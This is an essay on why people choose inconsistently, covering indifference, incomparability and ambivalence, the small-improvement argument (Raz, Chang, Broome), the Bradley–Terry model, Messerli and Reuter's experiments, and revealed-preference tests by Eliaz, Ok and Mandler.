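# Indifference, incomparability and ambivalence as causes of inconsistent choice

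## Three reasons for choosing differently on different occasions

People often choose inconsistently, taking one option over another on one occasion and doing the reverse on the next, although neither option has changed. In *Indifference, indecisiveness, experimentation, and stochastic choice*, Ok and Tserenjigmid (2022) cite experiments going back to 1969 and note that reversals occur even when very little time passes between the choices. A person may reverse herself for any of three reasons, which look alike to an observer: she may find the two options equally good, she may find neither better without finding them equal, or strong opposing reasons may pull her both ways.

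Suppose a researcher asks a woman ten times, over several weeks, whether she would take A or B. She has to choose one each time, a format researchers call forced choice. She chooses A five times and B five times. Her choice consistency, the share of repetitions on which she gives her more frequent answer, is 50%, the lowest possible with two options. Quite different causes could produce this record.

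Perhaps A and B are two kettles from the same factory, with handles in slightly different shades of grey. She needs a kettle and does not care which, so she names whichever comes to mind. The philosopher Ullmann-Margalit described the pure form of this situation, in which someone offers a guest a bowl of candies that look identical. The guest may take only one and would rather have one than none, but has no reason to take one candy rather than another. Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser called this picking. They reserved "choosing" for cases in which the act is "determined by the differences in one's preferences" over the alternatives, as Sunstein quotes them in *Picking vs. Choosing*.

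A and B could also be careers. In Joseph Raz's example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* retells, a woman chooses between a successful life as a lawyer and a successful life as a clarinettist. She can list the merits of each at length. Neither career seems better to her, but she would be reluctant to call them equally good, because that would suggest it made no difference which one she had. She answers "lawyer" on days when she thinks about security and "clarinettist" on other days.

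In the last case, A and B are duties. Jean-Paul Sartre told of a student in occupied France who had to choose between joining the Free French to fight the Nazis and staying at home with his mother, who depended on him. If the woman were in his place, she would have a powerful reason for each answer, and whichever she gave, she would feel that she was failing someone.

### Preference, indifference and incomparability

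Logicians and economists build their account of such cases on one relation, weak preference. A ≽ B means that the person holds A to be at least as good as B. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* sets out, strict preference and indifference both follow from it. One asks whether A ≽ B holds and then whether B ≽ A holds, and the two answers can combine in four ways:

| A ≽ B? | B ≽ A? | How the options stand |
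|---|---|---|
| yes | no | strict preference for A, written A ≻ B |
| no | yes | strict preference for B, written B ≻ A |
| yes | yes | indifference, written A ∼ B |
| no | no | incomparability |

Two options are incomparable when neither is weakly preferred to the other. Most of economics rules this out by assuming completeness, which means that for any two options A and B, A ≽ B or B ≽ A (or both). A second standard assumption is transitivity, which means that if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.

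Completeness is a strong requirement, because a person who must take one of five things and knows which she likes best doesn't need to rank the other four. The entry *Preferences* also distinguishes gaps in a ranking by how they could be filled. Some can be filled in only one way, once the person reflects or learns more, because she had a complete ranking all along. Others could be filled in several ways, and nothing yet determines which. Still others may never be filled, because the advantages on either side are hard to compare on a common scale. The entry's example is a person who cannot say whether she would rather see the pyramids of Giza destroyed or the giant panda extinct. A gap of the first kind is a poor example of incomparability, since one option was better for her all along and she had not yet worked that out.

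Transitivity is a problem when options are very close. The same entry describes 1,000 cups of coffee, the first with no sugar and each later cup with one grain more than the one before. Nobody can taste a single grain, so a drinker will call any two neighbouring cups equally good. If indifference were transitive, the drinker would also have to call the first and last cups equally good, but they plainly taste different. The relation between neighbouring cups is better described as near-equality, a difference in value too small for the person to detect or act on reliably. Ok and Tserenjigmid model this with a threshold δ, such that the person strictly prefers x to y only when the utility of x exceeds that of y by more than δ. The kettles may well be a case of near-equality. If the woman likes the darker handle slightly more, the difference is too small to steer her answers.

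The bottom row of the table has several names. *Incommensurable Values* follows many philosophers in using "incommensurable" where neither option is better and the two are not equal, and keeping "incomparable" for options between which no positive relation holds. The distinction is meant to leave room for the philosopher Ruth Chang's proposal, in *Hard Choices* (2017), that the careers are "on a par", a fourth relation in which two options are comparable although neither is better and they are not equally good. But A ≽ B means "better or equal", so a pair on a par still gets two noes in the table, and parity can count as a form of incomparability for the purpose of explaining a five-to-five split. Economists tend to describe the same row from the chooser's side and call it indecisiveness.

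The small-improvement test is the usual way to show that a pair belongs in the bottom row rather than the row above. It involves making one option slightly better and seeing whether that settles the choice.

### Relations between options and states of mind

Indifference and incomparability are both relations between options in a person's ranking. In *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, Wang (2025) gives the example of two bags of fruit, one with three apples and four oranges and the other with one apple and seven oranges. One shopper may be indifferent between the bags, while another may find them incomparable. Apples differ from oranges in the same way for both shoppers, so whether the bags are incomparable depends on the shopper's preferences between them, not on the difference in kind between the fruits.

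Ambivalence, by contrast, is a state of mind in which a person holds strong evaluations for and against the same thing at once. A conflict of duties readily produces it, because the duty to take one option is a reason against the other. The student, for example, sees leaving for the war as right but also as desertion.

Ambivalence and incomparability are easy to confuse, and a well-known definition of ambivalence makes this more likely. For the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, an ambivalent person has conflicting desires and has not settled which of them she wants to act on. Frankfurt adds that such a person prefers neither alternative and does not like them equally, which is nearly the same as the bottom row of the table. If Frankfurt were right, ambivalence would always involve incomparability.

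Swindell (2010), in *Ambivalence*, gives good grounds for doubting this. Swindell agrees with Frankfurt that ambivalence is a structure of the will, typically accompanied by a feeling of being torn, but argues that it can survive a decision. In one of Swindell's examples, John is engaged to Chris, with whom he has a young daughter, and has begun to feel a call to the priesthood. After some turmoil, John decides for the family and means it, but he still feels the pull of the Church, most strongly when driving past a church. Swindell calls this state, in which John has a settled preference and is still torn, residual ambivalence.

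If someone asked John the same question ten times, he might choose the family eight times and the priesthood twice, both times on days when he had passed a church. Those two answers would be lapses from a ranking he still holds, so they would not be evidence of a gap in it.

A person can also be ambivalent between options of equal value. In *Sophie's Choice*, a guard at a Nazi camp forces a mother to choose which of her two children will live. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the options may be equally bad and her obligations to the two children equally strong, so her anguish does not show that the options are incomparable. Incomparability, by contrast, can leave a person calm. In Chang's example, someone tastes a lemon sorbet and a slice of apple pie and judges that neither is tastier, but that they are not equally tasty either. And someone who is indifferent between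 a day at the beach and a day in the park, another of Swindell's examples, may feel no pull towards either.

The explanation is harder to identify when a person is torn and cannot decide. Swindell describes Mr. X, a 70-year-old man whom a car accident has left paralysed from the neck down and on a ventilator. He must say whether doctors should withdraw it. After weeks of talking with his family, his physicians and an ethicist, he still does not know what he wants. Swindell calls this paralysing ambivalence. Living on and dying may be incomparable for him, or one may be better by his own standards and he has not managed to see it. His state of mind is the same either way, which is why the duties in the last of the woman's histories do not clearly belong in one row of the table. Wang treats Sartre's student as a standard case of incomparability. That is plausible, but it needs an argument about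 how the options relate to each other, because the student's distress does not establish that they are incomparable.

### The Bradley–Terry model

Most statistical work on comparisons leaves all this out. The usual tool is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952 and gives every option a single number, its score. If A has score a and B has score b, then

P(A chosen over B) = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b)).

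The chance of choosing A over B depends only on the difference between their scores. If A's score is 1 higher than B's, the chance is 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), or about 73%. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) describes the model as the dominant approach to learning from pairwise comparisons. Its uses include training language models on people's judgements of which of two responses is better.

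The woman chose each option in five of her ten answers, which gives an estimated chance of 50%. The formula yields 50% only when a − b = 0, so the two kettles get equal scores, as do the two careers and the two duties. The size of the scores can't show that the duties are weightier, because adding the same constant to every score changes no probability. Two kettles scored 1 and 1 and two duties scored 100 and 100 both give 50%.

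People who use the model know this. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) cautions that the model does not treat human values as literally scalar, and recommends it because it leads to a simple training objective. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, trace the difficulty to the standard assumption of completeness, under which a person can always state either a preference or indifference. They note that engineers commonly discard the comparison when someone declines to choose. No formula could identify the cause of the woman's split answers from her choice frequencies for a single pair. Inattention, missing information about the options and experimentation (occasionally trying something other than one's favourite) can also split a person's answers.

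### Why the cause matters

Suppose someone has to act on the woman's answers and proposes to toss a coin. For the kettles this is harmless, because she loses nothing if they are equally good and almost nothing if they are nearly so.

Philosophers disagree about the choice between the careers. On the view that *Incommensurable Values* calls optimisation, a choice is justified only if the option is at least as good as the alternatives, so if the careers are incomparable, no choice between them is justified, whether made by coin or otherwise. The economist Amartya Sen's weaker standard, maximisation, requires only that the option be no worse than the others, and either career meets this standard. Chang thinks that a person can only "plump" for one of two strictly incomparable options, a choice outside the scope of reason. But if the careers are on a par, Chang argues, the person can give herself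 a new reason for choosing one by committing herself to it, which tossing a coin cannot do.

There is also a practical worry that a person who accepts either option each time may end up worse off than she began, even though she can defend each exchange as a move between incomparable options. She may swap the life of a clarinettist for a legal career, and later swap that for a slightly worse career in music than the one she gave up.

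Wang compares Sartre's student with someone choosing between Lisbon and Barcelona for a holiday, whose options may be incomparable. Tossing a coin seems entirely appropriate for the holiday but unfitting for the student. If both pairs of options are incomparable, then the relation between the options cannot be the only thing that makes a coin toss objectionable, and what the person has at stake must also matter.

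With the duties, the main problem with tossing a coin, or accepting a bare "A", is that it hides something the person cares about. The risk of the coin landing on the wrong side matters less. If a clerk had handed Mr. X a form with two boxes, "withdraw" and "continue", he might have ticked one on the first afternoon, and nobody reading the form later would have known that he could not decide.

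## The argument from small improvements

Suppose the woman who keeps switching between law and music learns that the legal career would now pay her another $1,000 a year. If she found the two careers equally good before, she should now prefer law, because it has improved. If she still keeps switching, it seems she never found them equally good. Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument.

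The idea of adding a small bonus to test whether someone is really indifferent goes back to the statistician Leonard Savage in 1954. The philosopher Ronald de Sousa used it to argue for incomparability in 1974, in a passage quoted in Raleigh's *The Argument From Small Improvement is a Red Herring*. De Sousa imagined a woman whose virtue somebody is trying to buy. She has no preference between her virtue and either $1,000 or $1,500, but she prefers $1,500 to $1,000. Joseph Raz turned this pattern into a general test in 1986. As van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens summarise it in *Small amendment arguments* (2024), two valuable options are incomparable if neither is better and there could be a third option that is better than one of them but not better than the other. In *The Possibility of Parity* (2002), Chang calls this the strongest existing argument for incomparability but draws a different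 conclusion from it.

### Where transitivity comes in

Let A be the legal career, A+ the same career with the raise, and B the musical career. The woman makes three judgments:

- Neither A nor B is better than the other.
- A+ is better than A.
- A+ is not better than B.

If A and B were equal, anything better than A would also be better than B, so A+ would be better than B. She judges that it is not, so A and B are not equal. Since neither is better than the other, none of the three standard relations holds between them.

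The step from "better than A" to "better than B" requires PI-transitivity (P for preference, I for indifference): if x ≻ y and y ∼ z, then x ≻ z. Van Hees and colleagues prove that, for any three options that fit the three judgments, the conclusion follows if and only if PI-transitivity holds among those options. They also show that the argument can use other small changes. A researcher could make A slightly worse and see whether B is now preferred, which requires the mirror-image principle that x ∼ y and y ≻ z imply x ≻ z. The change could also be neutral, as in their example of a music lover who enjoys two Bob Dylan concerts equally and prefers the second to an opera, but has no preference between the first and the opera. This version requires indifference to be transitive, which the example of cups of coffee with one extra grain of sugar already makes doubtful.

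Raleigh objects that the argument works equally well in reverse. If we assume completeness instead of transitivity, the woman must be indifferent between A and B, since she judges neither better. But she prefers A+ to A and does not prefer A+ to B, so PI-transitivity is false. Her judgments are inconsistent with holding both completeness and PI-transitivity, but they do not show which to give up. An orthodox decision theorist can keep both and deny that a fully rational person would make such judgments.

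Anyone who uses the argument against completeness needs a separate reason to trust transitivity more than completeness. The usual reason is the money pump, in which a trader exploits a person with intransitive preferences by selling her a series of exchanges, each of which she welcomes, until she has paid to end up where she started. Critics reply that a person who foresees this can refuse to trade. Raleigh leans weakly towards keeping transitivity, and quotes the game theorist Robert Aumann, who found completeness hard to accept even as an ideal of rationality. Keeping transitivity seems the better choice for considered judgments of value. It is much less safe to assume transitivity in a person's answers to a researcher, which can be intransitive simply because she cannot detect small differences.

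Johan Gustafsson and Nicolas Espinoza made a related objection in 2010. They argued that there may be a reason to accept each premise, but that these reasons conflict and so do not support the premises taken together. Erik Carlson replied in *The Small-Improvement Argument Rescued* (2011) that changing one of the premises removes the conflict. This change resolves the objection that the argument undermines itself, but Raleigh's reversal still applies to any version that relies on transitivity.

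### Incomparable, on a par, vague or unknown

People who accept the woman's three judgments still disagree about what they show. Raz thinks the careers are incomparable. If he is right, a small raise will not stop her switching between them, and the switching is not a mistake, because neither career is the right answer and there is nothing more about them for her to discover.

Chang accepts that neither career is better and that they are not equally good, but argues that they may still be comparable. She compares the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo, assuming that neither is more creative and that they are not equally creative. She then imagines a line of sculptors running from Michelangelo down to a hopeless one called Talentlessi, each slightly worse than the last in one respect. Mozart is clearly better than Talentlessi, so the two are comparable. Chang holds that a small change in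 one respect cannot make a comparable pair incomparable. Mozart is therefore also comparable with the sculptor one step above Talentlessi, and with the next, and so on up to Michelangelo. Since none of the three standard relations holds between Mozart and Michelangelo, a fourth must, which Chang calls parity.

Chang acknowledges that the principle about small changes has exceptions. Suppose that nobody can weigh one person's welfare against another's, and that one state is better than another only if somebody gains and nobody loses. A state in which two people have welfare levels of 10 and 9 is then incomparable with one in which they have 9 and 10. If the 9 in the second state rises to 10, that state becomes better than the first, so a small change has made an incomparable pair comparable. Chang therefore limits the principle to cases in which a person can trade one consideration off against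 another, as people do with salary and working conditions, which leaves some room for true incomparability.

Parity and incomparability predict the same answers from someone who keeps switching between two careers. But on Chang's account, if the careers are on a par, she could end the switching by committing herself to one.

The argument about Mozart also resembles an ancient puzzle. Removing one grain of sand never seems to turn a heap into something else, yet removing enough grains does. The puzzle arises because "heap" is vague, and Elson (2014) argues in *Heaps and Chains* that the chain of sculptors depends in the same way on the vagueness of "comparable".

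John Broome (1997) goes further and holds that hard comparisons are entirely vague. On this view it is neither true nor false that law is better than music for the woman, just as it may be neither true nor false that a man with thinning hair is bald. Broome relies on the collapsing principle: if it is false that B is better than A, and not false that A is better than B, then A is better than B. The legal career could come with a range of salaries. If law were definitely neither better nor worse than music over some interval of salaries, there would presumably be a vague boundary at the top of the interval, where it is false that music is better but unclear whether law is. The principle implies that law is better everywhere on that boundary, so the boundary would be sharp. Broome assumes that "better" has vague boundaries, and concludes that the whole interval is vague.

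Critics doubt the principle. In one example, a good cavalier is simply one who is not bald, and two cavaliers are alike except that one is definitely bald and the other is a borderline case. It is false that the bald one is better and not false that the borderline one is, so the principle implies that the borderline one is definitely better. Yet he would be better only if he were not bald, and it is unclear whether he is.

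Chang also replies to the vagueness view by contrasting borderline cases with hard comparisons. If Jack has to put Herbert, a borderline case of baldness, on either the "bald" pile or the "not bald" pile, he may as well toss a coin. If Jill puts Herbert on the other pile, they have nothing to argue about. But if they disagree about whether Mozart is more creative than Michelangelo, each can give arguments, and a coin toss would not be an appropriate way to settle it. A defender of vagueness could answer that people also argue about borderline cases when the answer has practical consequences, as they would over baldness if bald men paid less tax. Chang tries to exclude this by stipulating that nothing practical depends on the sorting, but it is hard to be confident about intuitions under that stipulation. If the vagueness view is right, the woman resembles someone who calls Herbert bald on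 Monday and not bald on Tuesday, since neither answer is wrong and no investigation would end the switching.

The case would be different if she simply did not know which career was better. The philosopher Donald Regan held that in hard cases one option is better or the two are equal, and that a rational person should judge only that she is uncertain which of these is true. If law is better, every "music" answer is a mistake that more information or longer thought might prevent. Wang describes Regan's view as a minority position, but it has recent defenders. Schulz (2023) develops a version in which one answer may be wrong even though the woman could never find out which.

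Chang gives several reasons to doubt that ignorance explains every case. Someone who tastes a pungent coffee and a fragrant tea may judge that neither tastes better to her, and that a slightly more fragrant tea would not taste better than the coffee either. It is hard to see what she could be missing about her own likings. In another example, a philosophy department committee reads all the published work of two candidates, Aye and Bea, consults widely, and concludes that neither has shown more talent. The committee has positive evidence for this conclusion, not just a lack of evidence that one is better.

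A more abstract argument doesn't rely on particular judgments. It starts with a legal career whose salary is so low that the career is worse than one in music, then raises the salary a dollar at a time until law is better. Chang assumes that a single dollar cannot turn a worse career into a better one, so there must be a salary at which law is neither better nor worse. If the careers were exactly equal at that salary, 50 cents more would make law better and 50 cents less would make it worse. Those two salaries are only a dollar apart, which contradicts the assumption, so the careers are not equal. The reasoning is valid, but someone who believes that values are precise will reject the assumption. The assumption would also seem plausible, whether or not it was true, to someone who could never notice a dollar's difference between two unlike careers.

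Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2022), in *The case for comparability*, argue that there are no incomparable pairs. They think the grammar of "more" and "as" guarantees that, of any two things that can be good to some degree, one is at least as good as the other, and that the same holds for "beautiful", "probable" and every other such adjective. They give this principle the same status as the rule that if the soup is better than the salad and the salad is better than the dessert, then the soup is better than the dessert. Linguists who study comparatives generally take the principle for granted, while many philosophers reject it. The linguist and philosopher Hans Kamp gave a typical reason in 1975. If Smith is much better at solving mathematical problems and Jones is more quick-witted, English has no rule for weighing these abilities against each other, so it may not be true that either person is cleverer.

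Some of Dorr and colleagues' arguments start from the principle that anything good is better than anything that is not. Suppose the raise is just enough that A+ is a good career and A is not. If the musical career is good, it is better than A, and if it is not good, A+ is better than it. Either way, one of the woman's judgments is false, which threatens the small-improvement argument. *In defense of value incomparability* (Risberg and Carlsson, 2024) defends the possibility of incomparable values against these arguments. Dorr and colleagues accept that "better" is often vague, and insist only that one option either is or is not better than another. Even if they are right, people may be unable to tell which option is better. Their view would therefore rule out incomparability and parity as causes of the woman's switching, but not vagueness or ignorance.

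### Differences too small to detect

A person can also lack a preference between two nearly equal options even after one is slightly improved. In 1956 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce described rankings of this kind, which he called semiorders. In a semiorder, the person has no preference until the difference in value exceeds a fixed detection threshold.

Suppose the woman's threshold is 5 units, and she values music at 50 and law at 47. The difference is 3, so she has no preference. A raise worth 6 units brings law up to 53. She prefers the improved legal career to the original, because they differ by 6, but she still has no preference between the improved career and music, because they differ by only 3. She has made all three judgments in the argument, although each career has a precise value and music was slightly better than the original legal career.

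Exactly equal careers can produce the same result. Suppose law and music are each worth 50 to her, and a $1,000 raise adds one unit. She doesn't have to detect that unit to know that the law job is better with the raise than without it, because the raise is stated in the offer. But she cannot tell whether law at 51 is better than music at 50. Most tests in the literature use an improvement like this, which is obvious when compared with the original option but easy to miss when compared with anything else.

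Chang responds in a footnote to the worry about undetectable differences. When someone cannot taste an added grain of sugar, she judges that the two drinks taste the same, whereas the coffee and the tea taste very different to her and she still finds neither better. This shows that she can tell the drinks apart, but not that she can measure how much she likes each. Two very different drinks may give her almost the same pleasure, and she could miss that small difference.

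A researcher can learn more by increasing the improvement until it settles the choice, and then doing the same with the other option. With a threshold of 5 units, the results would be:

| Value of law | Value of music | Raise for law that settles the choice | Raise for music that settles the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 47 | 50 | more than 8 | more than 2 |
| 50 | 50 | more than 5 | more than 5 |
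| 54 | 50 | more than 1 | more than 9 |

The result of a single test depends on the size of the raise. A raise of 1 unit for law settles none of these choices, a raise of 6 settles two of them, and a raise of 9 settles all three. But the two raises in each row always add up to 10, which is twice the threshold, so half their sum is the threshold and half their difference is the lead that one career has over the other.

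Suppose the researcher first offers the woman a choice between two orchestral posts and finds that a difference of 5 units is enough to decide it. If law and music need raises that add up to about 10, limited discrimination explains her switching without supposing that the careers are incomparable. But if law needs a raise of 40 and music a raise of 30, half the sum is 35, seven times her threshold for similar jobs, and a fixed threshold cannot explain that. Andreou's *Incomparability and the Huge Improvement Arguments* discusses variants of the argument that use very large improvements, which seem more promising partly because a big enough improvement exceeds any small difference.

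If a wide range of raises fails to settle her choice, that could mean the careers are incomparable or on a par over that range, or only that she is a poor judge of such different lives. People may be worse at comparing unlike things than like things, so her threshold may be higher for law and music than for two orchestras.

The test is least reliable where duties conflict. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong applied the argument to moral requirements, and Wang applies it to Sartre's student, who would still have no preference if he could contribute slightly more to the war, which is the very thing he cares about. But if someone offered the mother in *Sophie's Choice* $100 to name one child rather than the other, she would refuse to let the money count, even if her obligations to the two children were exactly equal. Perhaps no sum would sway her. Her refusal would not be evidence of incomparability,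 because an improvement can test for equality only if the person accepts it as a reason for choosing.

### What people say when asked

Messerli and Reuter (2016), in *Hard cases of comparison*, tested the argument with people recruited on the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk. In one study, 99 people compared a successful career as a lawyer with a successful career as an artist, and 97 others compared legal careers at two similar New York firms. Each person could answer that one option was better, worse, or neither better nor worse than the other. The researchers then added two extra holidays to one option and asked again. Finally, they asked whether a legal career with the holidays was better than one without. A second study followed the same plan with weekly leisure activities, using an extra dollar as the improvement. In that study, 105 people compared an evening with friends to playing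 sport, and 104 compared two fitness clubs.

The extra holidays settled most choices between the two firms. Of those who had first said that neither firm was better, 85% now chose the one with the holidays, and only 10% still had no preference. Between law and art, 42 people began without a preference, and 33 (79%) still had none after the improvement. The contrast was weaker in the leisure study. About 60% of those who began without a preference between friends and sport still had none when offered the dollar, while 77% of those without a preference between the clubs took it.

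Fewer people made all three judgments. Of the 33 who still had no preference after the holidays were added to law, 20 said that law with the holidays was better than law without them, which was not significantly above chance. In the leisure study, the corresponding figure was 71%, which was significant. Messerli and Reuter conclude that a substantial majority of people violate transitivity in hard cases, but they calculated that majority only among people who had already answered "neither" twice. Of the people who began without a preference, fewer than half in each study made all three judgments.

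The design also gave people no way to distinguish "equally good" from "impossible to compare", since "neither better nor worse" covers both. Messerli and Reuter doubt that the options were just too close to call, because they think people would then have seen their preference once the improvement was added. But with a threshold of 5 units and an improvement worth 1, people would still be unable to see it. Their better evidence is that the same two holidays settled the choice between law firms but not the one between law and art. A single threshold for all careers does not fit this result, although a higher threshold for unlike careers would.

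A third study measured how large the improvement had to be. Of 155 people, 71 had no preference between being a lawyer and being an architect. The researchers asked half of these 71 how many extra days of holiday a law firm would have to offer for them to prefer it, and asked the other half the same about an architecture firm. The averages were 11.4 days for law and 7.0 for architecture. By the arithmetic above, the group leaned towards architecture by about 2 days and had a threshold of about 9 days. For most people choosing between two law firms, the threshold was 2 days or less. These are averages over different people, but they suggest that the range without a preference is several times wider for unlike careers than for two similar jobs.

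Messerli and Reuter used the same answers to test strict incomparability. They reasoned that if the careers could not be compared at all, people would choose for the sake of the holidays alone, and those who valued holidays more would need fewer of them. They found no such relationship (a correlation of −0.07) and took this as evidence that people were comparing the careers roughly. This inference is weak because near-equality predicts the same relationship. Someone with a fixed threshold would also need fewer days to cross it if she valued each day more. The scale also ran only from 0 to 21, so participants could not answer that no number of holidays would be enough.

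A follow-up by Reuter and Messerli, *How Not to Characterize a Hard Choice*, found that most people violated transitivity only when the hard choice was important. Most also thought it appropriate to use a random procedure in hard cases, which many philosophers deny. Neither result fits the view that a failed small improvement and a reluctance to toss a coin are two signs of the same thing. If only the value relation between the options mattered, the importance of the choice should make no difference. People may treat two days' holiday or a dollar as too trivial to count in a serious decision, much as the mother would treat the $100.

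## What choice theory says can be observed

Messerli and Reuter asked people for their opinions of law and art, but economists have usually preferred to infer what people want from what they choose, an approach called revealed preference. In the version that Wang traces to Paul Samuelson and John Hicks, if a shopper takes one bundle of fruit when she could have afforded another, she prefers the first. This approach assumes completeness, so it doesn't allow for options that the shopper cannot rank. More recent theorists have dropped that assumption and tried to show that one can tell indifference from indecisiveness from people's choices. They have partly succeeded, but only with choices that involve more than one pair of options.

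### Why one pair is not enough

Two hypothetical women, Ella and Una, must each choose between a legal career, A, and a musical one, B. Ella is indifferent, so A ≽ B and B ≽ A both hold for her. Una is indecisive, so neither holds for her. Neither woman prefers one career to the other, so both toss a fair coin.

Any particular record of n answers has a probability of (1/2)ⁿ for both Ella and Una. For example, the record A, A, B, A, B, B, B, A, B, A has a probability of 1 in 1,024 for each of them. A researcher who starts out thinking that she is equally likely to be questioning Ella or Una will therefore still think so however many answers she collects. Looking at the number of As, the number of switches or the longest run of identical answers won't help, because these have the same distribution for both women.

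The coin need not be fair. If Una says "law" 70% of the time because it comes first on the form, Ella could do the same. Ella could follow any rule Una follows, because Ella's preferences don't count against either answer. A third woman, torn between two grave duties, could also toss a coin and leave the same record. So forced choices on a single pair cannot show which cause produced the answers, however many times the researcher repeats the question.

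### Adding a third option

Eliaz and Ok (2006), in *Indifference or indecisiveness?*, argued that an observer can sometimes tell the two apart after all. Their idea, as Ok and Tserenjigmid restate it, is that a person who is truly indifferent between two options treats them alike in comparison with everything else. Formally, x and y are indifferent when she strictly prefers neither and, for every other option z,

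x ≻ z if and only if y ≻ z, and z ≻ x if and only if z ≻ y.

If she prefers some option z to x but not to y, or prefers x to some z but doesn't prefer y to that z, then x and y are incomparable. The small-improvement argument uses the special case in which z is A+, the legal career with a raise. But z can be any option, including a third career that has little in common with the other two.

Suppose the researcher can find out every option that each woman would be willing to take from a given menu:

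| Menu | Ella would take | Una would take |
|---|---|---|
| A, B | A or B | A or B |
| A+, A | A+ | A+ |
| A+, B | A+ | A+ or B |
| A+, A, B | A+ | A+ or B |

The first two rows are the same for both women. The third row differs because the raise settles the choice for Ella but not for Una.

Una's choices violate the weak axiom of revealed preference, which economists long treated as a basic test of rationality. Suppose a person would take y from a menu that also contains x, and would take x from another menu that also contains y. The axiom requires her to be willing to take x from the first menu too. Una would take B from the full menu of three and A when only A and B are on offer, so the axiom requires her to be willing to take A from the full menu. She isn't, and with good reason, because the full menu also contains A+, which is better than A.

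Eliaz and Ok replaced this with a weaker rule, the weak axiom of revealed non-inferiority. The rule applies to an option x on a menu when, for every option y that she would take from that menu, she would also take x from some menu containing y. It then requires her to be willing to take x from the original menu too. Una would take A+ or B from the full menu. She would take A when B is available but never when A+ is, so the rule does not require her to be willing to take A from the full menu. In Lombardi's *What Kind of Preference Maximization Does the Weak Axiom of Revealed Non-Inferiority Characterize?*, the corresponding idea is that every rejected option is dominated by some chosen option, as A is by A+ here.

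The weaker axiom still rules some behaviour out. Suppose someone takes A over B, B over C and C over A, and takes only A when all three are available. She takes C over A, the only option she takes from the full menu, so the axiom requires her to be willing to take C from the full menu also. She isn't, so her choices do not come from maximising even an incomplete preference of this kind.

The method can prove incomparability, but it cannot prove indifference in the same way. Ribeiro (2016), in *Preordens regulares e indiferença comportamental*, describes the third option as a kind of proof that two others are incomparable. Eliaz and Ok call a preference relation "regular" if such a proof exists for every incomparable pair. Ribeiro shows that if an incomplete preference can explain a set of choices, exactly one regular preference can explain them too. Regularity is therefore a convention, though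 a harmless one for explaining choices. If no third option separates two careers, Eliaz and Ok count the person as indifferent between them, even if she insists they are incomparable. The researcher may also have failed to offer the option that would have separated them.

The proof of incomparability also depends on transitivity. Raleigh reverses the small-improvement argument by keeping completeness and giving up transitivity, and this reversal works as well on Una's observed choices as on her stated judgments. A detection threshold would also produce Una's column of the table, just as it can produce the three judgments in that argument. So the third option separates exact indifference from everything else, including near-equality.

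In practice, a person usually takes one thing from a menu, but the table requires a list of everything she would have been willing to take. Cajueiro and Ribeiro (2025), in *Are People Maximizing an Incomplete Preference?*, studied the case where the researcher also has no control over which menus people face. They found that testing whether choices fit a preference becomes computationally hard when the preference isn't assumed to be complete, and may require an infinite amount of data.

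### Sequences of trades

Mandler (2009), in *Indifference and incompleteness distinguished by rational trade*, looked for the difference between indifference and incompleteness in sequences of trades. A sequence is harmful if it leaves a person with something worse than she had at the start. On this account, she is indifferent between two options if swapping one for the other can never turn a harmless sequence into a harmful one. If swapping two unranked options can do this, her preferences between them are incomplete.

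Una starts with A+, the better-paid legal career. She has no preference between A+ and B, the music career, so she agrees to swap. She also has no preference between B and A, the legal career without the raise, so she agrees to swap again. Each swap seemed unobjectionable, but she has lost the raise. Ella would have refused the first swap because she prefers A+ to B. She can safely swap A for B as often as she likes. If she later ends up with something worse than A, it is also worse than B, so a later trade must have caused the loss.

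Mandler (2025), in *The Myth of the Indifference Curve*, shows that this definition is equivalent to saying that indifferent options have the same set of better options and the same set of worse ones, so the two approaches distinguish indifference from incomparability in the same way. Mandler nevertheless denies that one-shot choices can reveal any difference between indifference and incompleteness. As Ribeiro points out, only strict preferences matter for explaining what a person takes from a menu. She takes an option because nothing on the menu is better, whether she regards the remaining options as equal or as incomparable. Eliaz and Ok also require that the labels fit together transitively. The difference between indifference and incomparability starts to matter to the person herself once one exchange can lead to another.

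Una can protect herself by trading only for things she strictly prefers to what she has, a policy Mandler sets out in the *Introduction* to the 2025 book *Economics without Preferences*. She then keeps A+ when someone offers her B, so the harmful sequence never begins.

This policy produces inconsistent choices of its own. If Una is working as a lawyer in January, she turns down an offer from an orchestra. If she is playing in the orchestra by June, she turns down an offer from the law firm. A researcher who recorded only "law" in January and "music" in June would see a reversal, but one who also recorded her current job would see that she keeps what she has both times. Economists usually call this status quo bias and treat it as a failure of rationality, but Mandler regards it as what a rational person should do when she cannot rank her options.

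The explanation is attractive because it accounts for the difference between what people demand to give something up and what they will pay to get it. If Una cannot say exactly what an hour of free time is worth to her, she may refuse to sell one for less than $60 or buy one for more than $20, and have no ranking of the hour against amounts in between. But a person with complete preferences who dislikes losses could name the same two prices, and so could someone who finds changing jobs a nuisance. Refusing to trade in either direction is therefore weak evidence that a person finds the options incomparable. An absence of harmful trades is not evidence that she is indifferent either, since Una's policy avoids them.

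Mandler argues more broadly that genuine indifference is rare. On the textbook account, in which preferences are continuous and more of a good is always better, the bundles indifferent to a given bundle of two goods form a thin curve, and a bundle picked at random would almost never lie exactly on it. Yet people often say they have no preference, as when Jamie and Pat are choosing a film and each tells the other to decide because "I am indifferent". Mandler concludes that most of these people are unable to rank the options. This follows if people who report no preference must either find the options exactly equal or be unable to rank them. But if people can't detect small differences in value, the thin curve becomes a broad band without any incomparability. Two identical kettles are also equally good, however rare exact ties may be among bundles of goods. The argument is more convincing against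 the textbook model than in favour of any particular replacement.

### Several utility functions that must agree

Someone with complete preferences over a limited set of options can represent them with one utility function, which gives each option a number and ranks the options by those numbers. Incomplete preferences need a set of utility functions instead. In this multi-utility representation,

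A ≽ B if and only if u(A) ≥ u(B) for every function u in the set.

If some of the functions rank A higher and others rank B higher, the person has no preference between A and B. Mandler suggests that this can happen when the person regards several ways of weighing the considerations as reasonable and ranks the options only when all of those ways agree.

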